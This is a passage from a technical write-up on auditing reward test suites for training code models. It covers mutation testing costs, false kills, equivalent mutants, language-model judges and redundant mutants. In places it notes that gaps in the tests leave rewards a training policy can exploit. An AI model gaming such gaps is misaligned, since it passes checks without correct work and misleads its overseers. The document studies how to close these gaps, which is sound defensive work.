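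It is less clear that a higher TNR caused the gains. Cai and colleagues trained the same model on several suites, and a suite with a higher TNR didn't always produce a better model. HardTests had a TNR of 89.2%, compared with 81.5% for the original CodeContests tests, but the model trained on it solved slightly fewer problems (26.5% against 27.1%). HardTests also had the lowest TPR of the suites, so too many correct programs may have gone unrewarded. The smallest version of CodeContests+ had a higher TPR and TNR than the original tests, but it also produced a slightly worse model. Each suite was used for only one training run, so these differences are weak evidence about the effect of either rate.

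Some of the comparisons also changed more than the tests. Fu and colleagues chose 3,000 training problems separately with each set of tests, so the two models may have trained on different problems. In the RobustTests experiments, selecting a more varied subset of the existing tests accounted for 1.5 of the 2.4 points gained. This suggests that an auditor who can't produce new tests may still benefit from choosing better among the existing ones.

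### Tasks that have no submissions

Even large contest collections lack usable correct or incorrect solutions for many problems. Chambon and colleagues started with 12,275 CodeContests problems and kept 11,468 after removing unclear ones and any that overlapped with evaluation benchmarks. They needed both correct and incorrect Python solutions for each problem, so they dropped another 4,762 problems, of which 2,210 had only correct solutions, 1,045 had only incorrect ones and 1,507 had no usable solutions. After they reran the remaining solutions, only 3,928 problems had validated solutions.

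A newly written task, or an issue from a code repository, may come with only one reference solution. Planting faults in that solution is then the practical way to start, because it requires nothing else. The auditor can add attempts by several existing models, but a model provides both wrong programs and the correct ones needed for the TPR only if it sometimes solves the task and sometimes fails. Repository tasks also have no contest judge, so a person or a separately written set of tests has to decide whether each patch that passes is a real fix.

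## Running thousands of mutants at an affordable cost

Fixed rules can produce thousands of mutants in seconds, but the auditor then has to run the tests on every one. Without shortcuts, the processor time is

$$\text{time} = T \times M \times N \times s,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks, $M$ the number of mutants per task, $N$ the number of tests per suite and $s$ the seconds per test. Ten thousand short tasks with 50 mutants and 100 tests each, at 0.05 seconds per test, take 2.5 million seconds, or about 694 processor-hours. Five hundred repository tasks with 40 mutants each and a suite that runs for 120 seconds take about 667 hours.

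Reinforcement learning runs tests on a similar scale. If the policy writes 16 programs per task, one pass over the short tasks runs the suites 160,000 times, so the audit's 500,000 runs are about as many as three training passes.

Writing the mutants with a language model takes extra time. At the 2.57 seconds per mutant that Wang and colleagues measured for LLMut, it would add 357 hours for the short tasks and 14 hours for the repository tasks. Language models also produce fewer trivial mutants, which saves some of that time during testing. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* found that its models cost more per mutant than the rule-based tool mutmut but less per useful fault.

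### Skipping unnecessary test runs

A test can't kill a mutant if it never runs the changed code. The auditor can run the tests once on the reference solution, record which lines each test runs, and then run each mutant only on the tests that run its changed line. This can save most of the time in a repository, but it saves little on a short function, where nearly every test runs nearly every line. If the tests that reach the patch account for a tenth of the suite's running time, the 667 hours fall to 67. Python code that runs when a module is first imported needs more care, because a coverage tool may not link those lines to every test that depends on them.

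Stopping at the first failing test saves more time, since one failure is enough to kill a mutant. If 80% of the mutants fail after a tenth of their tests, on average, and the other 20% survive them all, the average mutant needs 28% of the tests. That would reduce processor time from 694 hours to 194 for the short tasks and from 67 to 19 for the repository tasks. On 64 processors, the short tasks would take about three hours and the repository tasks less than 20 minutes.

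Stopping early helps most with mutants that loop forever. With a three-second limit per test, two such mutants could take 600 seconds on 100 tests, while the task's other 48 mutants take 240 seconds in total. If the auditor stops at the first timeout, each looping mutant adds only about three seconds.

The order of the tests also matters. PIT runs the fastest tests first. Shi, Bell and Marinov (2019) simulated several orders in *Mitigating the Effects of Flaky Tests on Mutation Testing*, and fastest-first came much closer to the best possible order than to the worst. For repository tasks, it probably makes sense to start with the fail-to-pass tests, since they check the behaviour the patch changed.

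Neither saving changes the score if the tests are deterministic, and many auditors will need only the score. But stopping early leaves the kill table incomplete, and an auditor needs the whole table to work out which mutants are redundant or which tests to keep.

Later rounds take much less time. Killed mutants stay killed when a test is added, so only the survivors have to run, and only on the new test. For the short tasks, running one new test per task would take about 1.4 hours. *Teralizer* (2025) describes a tool for generalizing unit tests that spent 59% to 96% of its running time on mutation testing. The paper similarly recommends limiting mutation testing to new and modified tests.

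### Compiling once and sharing execution

In compiled languages, building the mutants can take a large share of the total time. In *Mutation Testing Optimisations using the Clang Front-end*, Vercammen, Demeyer and colleagues (2022) ran 55,000 mutants of CppCheck, a program that looks for errors in C++ code. This took 11.8 days, including 4.3 days of compiling.

A technique called mutant schemata puts all the mutants into one program and selects one with a switch when the tests run. For a function that multiplies two numbers, the combined program might look like this:

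```c
float f(float a, float b) {
    switch (mutant) {
        case 1:  return a + b;
        case 2:  return a - b;
        case 3:  return a / b;
        default: return a * b;
    }
}
```

The project then compiles once instead of 55,000 times. For CppCheck, this alone could save at most the 4.3 days, making the analysis about 1.6 times as fast. The main weakness is that a single invalid mutant breaks the whole build. Adding `a % b` to the function above would break it, because C++ doesn't define `%` for floating-point numbers. Vercammen and colleagues therefore use the compiler's analysis to remove invalid mutants first. With single compilation and other savings, their tool ran between 2 and 30 times as fast on five C++ projects.

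Split-stream execution also avoids repeating the start of each run. The program runs normally until it reaches a mutated statement, then splits into one process for each mutant. This helps most when a test has a long setup before it reaches the mutated code. An auditor of Python tasks can get part of the benefit by loading the libraries once and starting each mutant as a copy of that process. Open files, network connections and threads can behave differently in the copies, so tests that use them are safer to run separately.

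Even after mutants split off, versions that have produced the same value can share a process, because the rest of the function runs identically for them. The leap-year function from the μBERT example starts with `year % 4`, which the tool mutated in six ways. For the year 2024, the original and `year % 2` both give 0, while `year % 100` and `year % 400` both give 24, so the original and its six mutants need five processes instead of seven. *Faster Mutation Analysis via Equivalence Modulo States* (2017) reports that this grouping sped up split-stream execution by a further factor of 2.56 on average.

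### Judging a mutant by its internal state

Weak mutation saves more time by stopping each run right after the mutated code and comparing the program's internal state with the original's. If the states differ, the mutant counts as killed. This skips the rest of the program and the assertions at the end of the test.

Weak mutation uses the wrong definition of a kill for a reward test suite. For the year 2023, the original `year % 4` gives 3 and the mutant `year % 2` gives 1, so a comparison right after the `%` would count the mutant as killed. But neither value is 0, so both versions return "not a leap year" and the test passes. This mutant survived all four leap-year tests, so weak mutation would have hidden a real gap in the suite.

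The comparison can still rule out kills. Both expressions give 0 for 2024, 1900 and 2000, so those tests can't kill the mutant, and only the 2023 test has to run to the end.

### Running fewer mutants

If the audit is still too expensive, the auditor can leave out some mutants. Researchers have tried for decades to find a few operators that represent all the others. *On The Limits of Mutation Reduction Strategies* (Gopinath, Alipour and colleagues, 2016) reviews this work and cites one study in which operators that only delete code produced 80% fewer mutants with 92% accuracy. Another study found 28 of the 108 operators in a C tool to be sufficient. With fewer operators, the audit misses any gaps that only the discarded ones would have exposed.

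The alternative is to choose mutants at random, and Gopinath and colleagues calculated how much better a perfect selection could be. Suppose that the mutants fall into $k$ groups of equal size, and that the same tests kill every mutant in a group. A perfect method picks one mutant from each group. A random sample of $k$ mutants misses any given group with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

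when $k$ is large. It therefore covers about 63% of the groups, and the perfect method covers $1/(e-1)$, or 58%, more groups than that.

The advantage was much smaller in real programs. For each of 39 Java projects, Gopinath and colleagues used the full kill table to find a nearly minimal set of mutants that represented all the others. They then drew random samples of the same size, found the tests needed to kill each selection, and counted how many of the killable mutants in the whole project those tests killed. Selecting from the full kill table was only 13% better than random sampling on average, and 18% better at most. No real method can match this, because it would have to know the results before running the tests. In a follow-up study, *Mutation Reduction Strategies Considered Harmful*, Gopinath, Ahmed and colleagues found that no existing method they tried was more than 5% better than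 random sampling, and that many were worse.

This is good evidence against elaborate selection, at least when the aim is to avoid redundant mutants. It doesn't rule out selection for other purposes, such as avoiding mutants that are slow to run. Gopinath and colleagues also point out that the benefit of adding new kinds of mutants has no such limit. An auditor would probably do better to pool mutants from several sources and sample from the pool than to search for the best few operators.

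### How accurate a random sample is

For a random sample of $n$ mutants with a raw score of $p$, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

It is largest when $p$ is 0.5. The table gives this worst case, along with the processor time each sample would take in the two examples without any other savings.

| Mutants sampled | Margin of error | Short tasks | Repository tasks |
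|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 8 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 1.4 hours | 33 hours |
| 9,604 | ±1 point | 13 hours | 320 hours |

The last row is the sample size that Gopinath recommends on a web page for *How hard does mutation analysis have to be, anyway?* (2015). Mutants of the same program tend to live or die together, but he explains there that the formula requires only that the selection be random, not that the mutants be independent. The auditor must therefore draw from all the tasks at once. A thousand mutants from only 20 tasks would give a much less reliable estimate for the whole collection, because all the mutants of one task face the same suite.

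A sample large enough to measure the whole collection well is usually too small to measure any single task well. Sampling ten of a task's 50 mutants gives a margin of error of up to 28 percentage points. If only one of the 50 reveals a particular gap in the tests, a sample of ten has a 20% chance of including it.

Sampling therefore works better for measuring test suites than for repairing them. According to the review by Gopinath and colleagues, early studies found that 10% of the mutants reproduced the full score with 99% accuracy. But *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) cites evidence that a 10% sample loses 26% of fault detection and a 60% sample loses 6%. An auditor could use a sample to decide whether a collection needs work and then run all the mutants for the tasks that need repair.

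Google's developers use mutants mainly to find missing tests. The company's shared code has about two billion lines, too many to mutate in full, so its system mutates only the lines that a developer has just changed and shows some of the surviving mutants during code review (*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, 2021). Across 760,000 changes, it generated almost 17 million mutants and showed about 2 million, or between two and three per change. This saves computation and spares developers from reading about the many mutants that wouldn't lead to a useful test. But the mutants shown are not a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a mutation score.

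### Predicting results without running the tests

Predictive mutation testing trains a model on past results to predict whether a suite will kill a new mutant. Early methods relied on features such as whether the tests reach the mutated code and how likely a change there is to affect the output. *Predictive Mutation Analysis via Natural Language Channel in Source Code* (2021) predicts the result for each pair of mutant and test, partly from the names in the code, so it can fill in a whole table of which tests kill which mutants.

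The reported accuracy of such methods can be misleading if it includes mutants that no test reaches, because the auditor already knows from coverage that those survive. Suppose half of the mutants are unreached, and a model predicts all of those correctly but only 70% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 85%, but only the 70% matters to the auditor. *Contextual Predictive Mutation Testing* (2023) reports that the first machine-learning method became much less accurate without the unreached mutants.

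Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, predict the value of a new test instead of whether a mutant will be killed. Their model reads the source file, the existing tests and the proposed test, then predicts whether the enlarged suite will run correctly, whether it will cover more code, and whether it will kill more mutants. They trained it on Java, Python and Go examples they had labelled by running the tests.

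Their best model had an average F1 of 0.69 over the three targets. F1 is a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The F1 was 0.76 for coverage but 0.63 for killing more mutants, the target that matters most here. On tests written by newer models for other projects, the F1 for killing more mutants was 0.58 in Go, 0.59 in Python and 0.71 in Java.

A larger version of the model took less than three hours to make predictions for samples that took several days to build and run. But the model's estimates of how many tests were useful, meaning that they ran correctly and improved either coverage or the kill rate, were inaccurate. It predicted that 33% of GPT-5's tests were useful, close to the true 36%, but only because its errors partly cancelled out across languages. It predicted 41% in Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% in Java, where the true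 figure was 7%.

These results justify using the model to decide which proposed tests to run first, but not which ones to accept. Bruches and colleagues suggest using the model as a reward for training models that write tests, though they haven't tried this.

### False kills from timeouts

A mutant that changes a loop may never finish, so every tool needs a time limit. No general method can distinguish an endless program from a slow one, and tools and studies count timeouts differently. Stryker Mutator counts a mutant that times out as detected, according to its *mutant states and metrics* page. In their study of 39 Java projects, Gopinath and colleagues counted such mutants as undetected. *Measuring Coverage of Prolog Programs Using Mutation Testing* (2018) leaves them out of the score and sets the limit at twice the original running time plus a constant. If 70 of 100 mutants fail a test,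 10 time out and 20 survive, the raw score is 80%, 70% or 78% under these three rules, in that order.

If a program that times out during training earns no reward, a mutant that exceeds the same time limit under the same conditions is a real kill. False kills occur when the audit uses a stricter limit than training does, or runs so many mutants at once that the machine slows down. Before counting timed-out mutants as killed, the auditor should rerun them one at a time with the limit that training will use.

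### False kills from flaky tests

A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code. If it passes on the reference solution and fails by chance on a mutant, the mutant looks dead even though no test detected the change. Small failure rates add up over a large suite. With 100 tests that each fail by chance once in a thousand runs, a mutant that should survive has a 9.5% chance of a false kill. This would inflate a true score of 80% only to about 82%, but the auditor would never examine almost one in ten of the real survivors.

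Shi, Bell and Marinov studied this in 30 Java projects. All the tests they used passed in all 17 runs on the original code, so the projects appeared to have no flaky tests. Yet for 22% of the statements, some test reached the statement in some runs but not in others. In 9% of the mutant-test pairs, the test never reached the mutated code, although it had done so earlier. The overall mutation score could range from 77.7% to 82.0%, depending on how the affected mutants are counted. This also makes the first saving above less reliable, because a single coverage run may miss some of the tests that could kill a mutant.

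Researchers changed the mutation testing tool PIT to record whether each test ran the mutated code, and to repeat the test if it didn't. Repeating tests and isolating them from one another reduced the number of mutants with an unknown result by 79%. Full isolation, with a new process for every mutant-test pair, made each pair 52 times slower, so they tried faster forms of isolation first. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, used a similar check by adding a logging statement to each mutant.

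This check doesn't catch a flaky test that reaches the mutated code and then fails for an unrelated reason. A simple remedy is to rerun the test that killed the mutant on both the mutant and the reference solution, which takes only two extra test runs per killed mutant. If the failure doesn't recur on the mutant, the remaining tests should run as well. A test that sometimes fails on the reference solution needs repair or removal in any case, because it would also deny reward to correct programs.

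A mutation can make a stable test flaky. Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Test Flimsiness*, ran the tests of 28 Python projects 12,000 times each without mutations and another 12,000 times with them. They found this effect in 15 of the projects, though only 0.7% of the mutants caused it. One mutant removed part of the key that a program used to sort names. Some names then tied, and their order depended on how the file system listed them.

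If a mutant's result changes between runs, calling it killed or surviving after one run would be arbitrary. The program is wrong, but it passes some of the time, and a policy that wrote it would earn reward just as often. The auditor should record how often it passes all the tests and treat the mutant as a gap in the suite.

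## Deciding whether a surviving mutant is a real gap

After reruns remove the false kills, the auditor has a list of mutants that passed every test. Some reveal missing tests, and others are equivalent to the reference solution. Leap-year mutants E and G could still be either.

### Two proofs and a corrected score

The reference solution returns `(y%4==0 and y%100!=0) or y%400==0`. Mutant E replaces the outer `or` with an exclusive or, which gives a different result only when both sides are true. If the right side is true, 400 divides `y`, so 100 does too and the left side is false. The two sides are therefore never both true, and E is equivalent to the reference solution.

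Mutant G replaces `y%400==0` with `y%400<=0`, which makes a difference only if the remainder is negative. In Python, the remainder of an integer divided by 400 always lies between 0 and 399, so G is equivalent as well. In C, the remainder takes the sign of `y`, so `-1 % 400` is −1. A C version of G would classify the year −1 as a leap year, unlike the reference, so a test with that year would kill it.

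Removing E and G from the denominator raises the score of the suite {2024, 2023} from 3/8 to 3/6. Adding 1900 raises it to 4/6, and then adding 2000 raises it to 6/6. The perfect score covers only these mutants, and the four tests still accept the even-year mutant from the μBERT example.

### Why no tool can settle every case

Such proofs can't be fully automated. Let `P` be any program, and let `stops_within(P, n)` run `P` for `n` steps and return whether it has finished. Now take this reference solution:

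```python
def f(n):
    if stops_within(P, n):
        return 1
    return 0
```

Suppose a function runs a program `P` for `n` steps and returns 1 if `P` has stopped, or 0 otherwise, and a mutant changes `return 1` to `return 0`. If `P` ever stops, a test with a large enough `n` kills the mutant. If `P` never stops, the mutant is equivalent. A tool that could recognize every equivalent mutant could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. *(Un-)Covering Equivalent Mutants* (Schuler and Zeller, 2010) cites a 1982 paper by Budd and Angluin for the general result.

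Many individual cases are still easy to decide. The reference and mutants E and G use only remainders determined by `y%400`, so comparing them on 400 consecutive years would also prove that they are equivalent. Contest problems limit the size of their inputs, so checking every input is possible in principle but rarely in practice. For example, a list of ten whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 can take $10^{30}$ different values.

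When a full check is impossible, the auditor can run the mutant and the reference on many random inputs and compare the outputs. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) describe this kind of testing as a way to prove that two programs are equivalent or to give probabilistic evidence that they are. Any difference in output proves that the programs are not equivalent. If all the outputs match, the programs are unlikely to differ on a large share of inputs, but they may still differ on a few. Mutant C, the every-fourth-year rule, differs from the reference in 3 of every 400 years. A test of 100 random years would miss the difference 47% of the time, and a test of 1,000 would miss it about once in 1,800 attempts. Random inputs are much less useful when the difference appears only for a rare combination, such as two equal surnames in a list.

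### How many survivors are equivalent

Schuler and Zeller examined 140 surviving mutants, 20 from each of seven Java programs, all in code that the tests ran. They classified a mutant as non-equivalent only after writing a test that killed it. They found that 63 (45%) were equivalent, and the share ranged from 25% to 70% across programs. Classifying a mutant took 14 minutes and 28 seconds on average and 130 minutes at most.

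Equivalent mutants made up only about 7% of all mutants in these programs, but they accumulate among the survivors because tests remove only the others. If a fraction $e$ of all mutants is equivalent and the suite kills a fraction $k$, the equivalent share of the survivors is

$$\frac{e}{1-k}.$$

If 5% of mutants are equivalent and a suite kills 80% of all mutants, a quarter of the survivors are equivalent. If better tests raise the kill rate to 90%, half of the survivors are equivalent, and at 95% all of them are. As the suite improves, reviewers therefore find fewer real gaps per survivor they read.

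Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, found fewer equivalent mutants. They judged 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects and estimated that the share of equivalent mutants ranged from 1.8% to 5.2% across projects, with a median of 3.0%. The difference comes partly from the mutation operators. Some tools insert `++` or `--` next to a variable, which changes nothing if the program never reads the variable again, but Major, the tool used in this study, has no such operator. Mutants written by language models may be equivalent more often, since Tip and colleagues judged 20% of LLMorpheus's surviving mutants to be equivalent.

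Kushigian and colleagues took an average of five minutes to judge each mutant. Even at that speed, judging every survivor in a large collection is hardly feasible. The 10,000 short tasks in the earlier example have 500,000 mutants. If a fifth survive, judging them would take about 8,300 hours at five minutes each, or 24,000 hours at Schuler and Zeller's pace. By comparison, running all the tests without any shortcuts would take 694 processor-hours.

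People also misjudge mutants. *Trivial Compiler Equivalence* (Papadakis, Jia and colleagues) describes an experiment by Acree in which testers classified 25 equivalent and 25 killable mutants. They were right in about 80% of cases. In 12% they mistook an equivalent mutant for a killable one, and in 8% they mistook a killable mutant for an equivalent one. The second kind of mistake matters more for a reward, because it leaves a gap that the policy can exploit.

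### Proving equivalence automatically

A test kills a mutant only if it runs the changed code, the change alters the program's internal state, and the altered state affects an output that the test checks. For an equivalent mutant, at least one of these steps is impossible. In Kushigian and colleagues' sample, only 2% of the equivalent mutants were in code that could never run, 67% never altered the state, as with E and G, and 31% altered it without affecting the output. A mutant of this last kind might change a variable's starting value just before the next line overwrites it.

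Trivial Compiler Equivalence, the simplest automatic check, compiles the reference and the mutant and compares the resulting machine code. If the code is identical, the mutant is equivalent. Compiler optimization helps because it removes useless instructions and rewrites different expressions into the same form. On 18 C programs with 990 known equivalent mutants, the method found 10% of them without optimization and 30% with it. It took less than three seconds per mutant on larger programs.

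The result doesn't carry over to every language. Kushigian and colleagues tried the method on 215 equivalent Java mutants and detected only 3% with the standard compiler and 5% with an additional optimizer. They attribute the much better results of an earlier Java study mostly to the operator that inserts `++` and `--`, whose equivalent mutants are easy for an optimizer to recognize. Python's standard compiler optimizes very little, so an auditor of Python tasks should expect even less from comparing compiled code.

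Constraint solving is more powerful but harder to apply. A tool translates the conditions for a killing test into a formula, and a solver then searches for an input that satisfies it. For mutant E, the formula requires `y` to be divisible by 4 and 400 but not by 100. The solver can prove that no such number exists. For a mutant that is not equivalent, the solver may return an input that the auditor can turn into a test.

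The method in *Using State Infection Conditions to Detect Equivalent Mutants* (2013) checks only mutants whose changed line is run by the tests without the change affecting the program's state. It traces each path from the changed line back to the start of the function and collects the conditions under which the change would affect that state. If no path can satisfy them, the mutant is equivalent.

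Papadakis and colleagues cite experiments in which constraint solving found 47% of equivalent mutants, but the largest program had 29 lines. *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) reports results for programs of 13 to about 380 lines. These small program sizes are a serious limitation for repositories but a much smaller one for short tasks. The solver must also follow the rules of the language the code is written in, since it should find no killing input for G in Python but should return a negative year in C.

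Kushigian and colleagues noticed that many equivalent mutants follow a few common patterns, and wrote ten rules that suppress them before any tests run. One rule covers a change from "or" to "not equal" when the two conditions can't both be true, as in mutant E. Their version compares ranges of values, so it would probably need extending to handle divisibility. Another rule covers a change from `== 0` to `<= 0` when the value is the length of a list, which can't be negative. A Python tool could treat remainders the same way and suppress G.

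The rules found 63 of the 215 equivalent mutants (29%) and suppressed no killable mutant in that sample. On 1.2 million mutants from 19 projects, they found 8,776 equivalent ones in a little over an hour of processor time. Comparing compiled code, using the additional optimizer, found 2,124 in 2,938 hours. Some of the rules are not strictly proofs, because they assume that code follows the usual conventions. A programmer could write a collection that returns a negative size.

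The operators that produce the most equivalent mutants often produce the most useful ones too, so an auditor who drops them may lose useful mutants. Changing `a < b` to `a >= b` almost never produces an equivalent mutant, but nearly any test that runs the line will kill the mutant. Changing `a < b` to `a != b` makes a difference only when `a` is greater than `b`. In many loops that can't happen, but where it can, a surviving mutant reveals a missing test that the cruder change would not.

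### Ranking survivors by their effect on coverage

Schuler and Zeller tried to identify the killable mutants instead. They ran the existing tests on each mutant and counted how often each statement ran. If the counts changed in any function other than the mutated one, they predicted that the mutant was not equivalent. The prediction was correct for 75% of the mutants they flagged, and they flagged 56% of the killable ones.

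The method flagged about 57 of the 140 survivors, and 43 of those were killable. The other 83 included 34 killable mutants, so discarding them would have hidden almost half of the gaps. The method is more useful for deciding which survivors to read first, because 93% of the mutants were killable in the quarter of the flagged group that changed coverage in the most functions.

It failed completely on one library, where several mutants disabled a cache. The functions then created a new object at every call, which changed the counts greatly, but they still returned correct results. It also doesn't work on single-function tasks, because there is no other function in which to observe a change.

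### Language models as judges

Tian, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection*, compared models using 3,302 Java mutants, half for training and half for testing. The best was UniXCoder, a small model (110 million parameters) fine-tuned on labelled examples, with 94% precision and 82% recall. GPT-4, given only a prompt, had 67% precision and 54% recall. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, added 1,088 C mutants and three newer model families, and again found that fine-tuning worked far better than prompting.

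These percentages are averages over the two classes, equivalent and killable, which makes a weak judge look better than it is. A judge that calls every mutant killable still has an average recall of 50%. The counts in the table are back-calculated from the published averages.

| Judge | Language | Equivalent mutants recognized | Killable mutants labelled equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXCoder, trained further | Java | 160 of 249 | 9 of 1,401 |
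| GPT-4 with a prompt | Java | 23 of 249 | 24 of 1,401 |
| CodeT5+, trained further | C | 438 of 453 | 11 of 91 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | C | 23 of 453 | 2 of 91 |

GPT-4 recognized fewer than one in ten of the equivalent Java mutants, and more than half of its "equivalent" labels were wrong. The trained models did much better, but CodeT5+ mislabeled 12% of the killable C mutants as equivalent. Both trained models were also tested on mutants from the same few programs as their training mutants, an advantage that an auditor's judge might lack.

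The prompting results are out of date. They come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and other models that are old or small, and the prompt allowed only a yes-or-no answer. A current model that can reason at length and run code would probably do much better, but neither study tested one.

A judge that can run code can check some of its answers. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini predict how a Python mutant would behave, run an experiment on both the original and the mutant, and revise its ideas for up to ten rounds. If the model produced a test that passed on the original and failed on the mutant, this showed that the mutant was not equivalent. The model could also declare a mutant equivalent, but most of the mutants it labeled this way were not. An auditor should therefore accept a model's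 killing test after running it, but treat a claim of equivalence as a suggestion until it comes with a checkable proof.

### How a judge's mistakes change the score

Suppose that a suite kills 800 of 1,000 mutants, and that the 200 survivors consist of 50 equivalent mutants and 150 real gaps. The true mutation score is 800/950, or 84.2%. A judge's recall $r$ is the share of the equivalent mutants that it recognizes, and its precision $p$ is the share of its "equivalent" labels that are right. If there are $E$ equivalent mutants among the survivors, the judge removes $Er/p$ mutants from the denominator, and the reported score is

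$$\frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - Er/p}.$$

| Judge | Equivalent mutants removed | Real gaps removed | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Precision 100%, recall 30% | 15 | 0 | 81.2% |
| Precision 80%, recall 80% | 40 | 10 | 84.2% |
| Precision 50%, recall 100% | 50 | 50 | 88.9% |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 84.2% |

The reported score is too low when precision is higher than recall and too high when it is lower. When the two are equal, the errors cancel and the score is correct, even if the judge is poor. The judge with 80% precision and recall reports the same score as the perfect one but hides ten gaps. An accurate score is therefore no evidence that the judge has sorted the individual mutants correctly.

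For a reward test suite, precision matters more than recall when labeling mutants equivalent, because a real gap removed by mistake may never get a test, while an equivalent mutant left on the list takes someone only a few minutes to review. It therefore makes sense to remove mutants automatically only with methods that rarely or never remove a real gap, such as comparing compiled code, and to use less reliable judges to rank the rest for human review.

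A judge's precision at identifying equivalent mutants may be different on survivors than on all mutants. A larger share of survivors are equivalent, which raises precision, but the killable survivors are subtler, which probably lowers it. An auditor should measure the judge's precision on survivors from the tasks in question.

### Correct programs that differ from the reference

Ordinary mutation testing treats any visible difference from the original program as a fault. A reward must instead reflect the task's requirements, which may allow the difference. If a C version of the leap-year task requires years to be positive, then mutant G is a correct solution even though a test with the year −1 would kill it. By the definition used so far, G would be equivalent, since it agrees with the reference on every valid input. But a tool that analyzes only the code would report G as killable and might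 suggest testing the year −1. The auditor should therefore record such mutants separately, as permitted alternatives.

Other permitted alternatives differ from the reference on valid inputs that have several acceptable answers. Suppose a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The reference searches from the left, and a mutant searches from the right. For the list 1, 4, 2, 3 and the target 5, the reference returns 1 and 4, and the mutant returns 2 and 3. A test that accepts only 1 and 4 would kill the mutant, but it would also reject every correct program that returns 2 and 3.

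Such a test can reverse the effect of training. Suppose a policy writes eight programs. Five are correct and pass, and three are wrong and fail. GRPO gives each correct program an advantage of about +0.77. If a new test rejects two of the correct programs because they behave like the permitted alternative, the advantage of those two falls to about −0.77, and training pushes the policy away from them.

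Whether a surviving mutant reveals a real gap also depends on which differences count as visible. Kushigian and colleagues called a mutant equivalent if no test could distinguish it through functions available to users or to other code in the same package, and they excluded differences in speed. Neither choice suits every reward. A repository issue may not describe the package's internal functions, so a test of those functions could be too strict. Contest problems usually have a time limit, so speed can matter. A mutant that disables a cache and runs a hundred times slower could be a permitted alternative in a library, but in a contest problem its survival could reveal a real gap in the tests.

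### Sorting the survivors

One practical approach is to search first for a separating input, an input on which the mutant and the reference behave differently. The auditor can try random inputs, values at the limits of the allowed range, a constraint solver or a language model. Whether the mutant reveals a real gap then depends on the search results and the task description.

| Verdict | Evidence it requires | Effect on the score |
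|---|---|---|
| Gap | A valid input on which the task rules out the mutant's behaviour | Counts as a survivor |
| Equivalent | A proof that no separating input exists | Leaves the denominator |
| Permitted alternative | A separating input, and a convincing argument that the task allows every such difference | Leaves the denominator |
| Undecided | None of the above | Widens the reported range |

One acceptable difference isn't enough to call a mutant a permitted alternative. The mutant that searches from the right might return a valid pair for most lists but crash when the list has only two numbers. The auditor therefore has to keep looking for a harmful difference, or explain why every difference must be harmless.

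A reviewer can help judge whether the mutant's output is wrong by looking at the task, the input and both outputs without knowing which came from the reference. Otherwise the reviewer may assume that only the reference's output is correct. It also helps to check existing correct solutions, because if one of them gives the same output as the mutant, a test that rejects this output would also reject that solution. Sometimes the task is unclear, and the best remedy is to add a sentence to it, such as "all years are positive".

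A killed mutant can also be a permitted alternative, in which case the suite contains an over-strict test. Checking every killed mutant would take too long, but those that only one test kills are a reasonable place to start.

Some survivors will remain undecided. If $K$ mutants are killed, $G$ are confirmed gaps and $U$ are undecided, the mutation score lies between

$$\frac{K}{K+G+U} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{K}{K+G}.$$

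Suppose the 200 survivors in the earlier example turn out to be 90 gaps, 30 equivalent mutants, 20 permitted alternatives and 60 undecided cases. The score is then between 84.2%, if every undecided mutant is a gap, and 89.9%, if none is.

Many studies report only the upper end. *Cerebro* (2021), which presents a method for selecting mutants, ran developers' tests and automatically generated ones on 153,823 Java mutants and killed 80.6%. It assumed that the rest were equivalent, which gives the combined tests a score of 100% by definition. This may be reasonable for comparing selection methods, but an audit that made the same assumption would miss every remaining gap.

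An auditor who needs only a score for a whole collection can judge a random sample of survivors instead of all of them. If the raw score is 80% and 90 of 200 sampled survivors are equivalent or permitted alternatives, the estimated mutation score is 88%, with a sampling margin of error of about 1.5 points. Judging the 200 survivors takes about 48 hours at Schuler and Zeller's pace. Undecided cases in the sample widen the range as before.

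## Why redundant mutants inflate the score

Removing the equivalent mutants corrects the denominator, but the score still counts every other mutant equally. Some of these are redundant. They add no information, because a suite that kills the others is certain to kill them too. In the leap-year example, A and H are redundant because any test that kills mutant F also kills them, so a suite that catches F's mistake gets credit for three kills.

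### Duplicates and subsumption

Duplicates are the simplest redundant mutants. They all behave the same way on every valid input, but differ from the reference solution on at least one. For example, cosmic-ray makes 11 mutants by replacing the `%` in `y%100!=0` in the leap-year reference. Six of the new conditions, including `y+100!=0` and `y*100!=0`, are true for every positive year, so those six mutants treat every fourth year as a leap year and are duplicates of mutant C.

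Duplicate mutants can make a score too high or too low. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out that an input that kills $N$ duplicates should count as killing one mutant but counts as killing $N$, and that surviving duplicates exaggerate how much work is left. Cosmic-ray makes 33 mutants from the three `%` signs in the leap-year function. The suite {2024, 2023, 2000} kills 22 of them, or 67%. Adding the single input 1900 kills ten more and raises the score by 30 percentage points, to 97%.

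Subsumption is a broader kind of redundancy. Mutant X subsumes mutant Y if some test kills X and no test can kill X without killing Y as well. Among the original leap-year mutants, C subsumes A, F subsumes A and H, and D subsumes B. No other mutant subsumes C, D or F, so these three form a minimal set. A suite that kills all three kills all six killable mutants. *Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants* (Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt, 2014) showed how to find such a set efficiently for a given collection of tests. Other researchers call the members of this set dominator, subsuming, disjoint or surface mutants.

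| Suite | Score on all killable mutants | Score on the minimal set |
|---|---|---|
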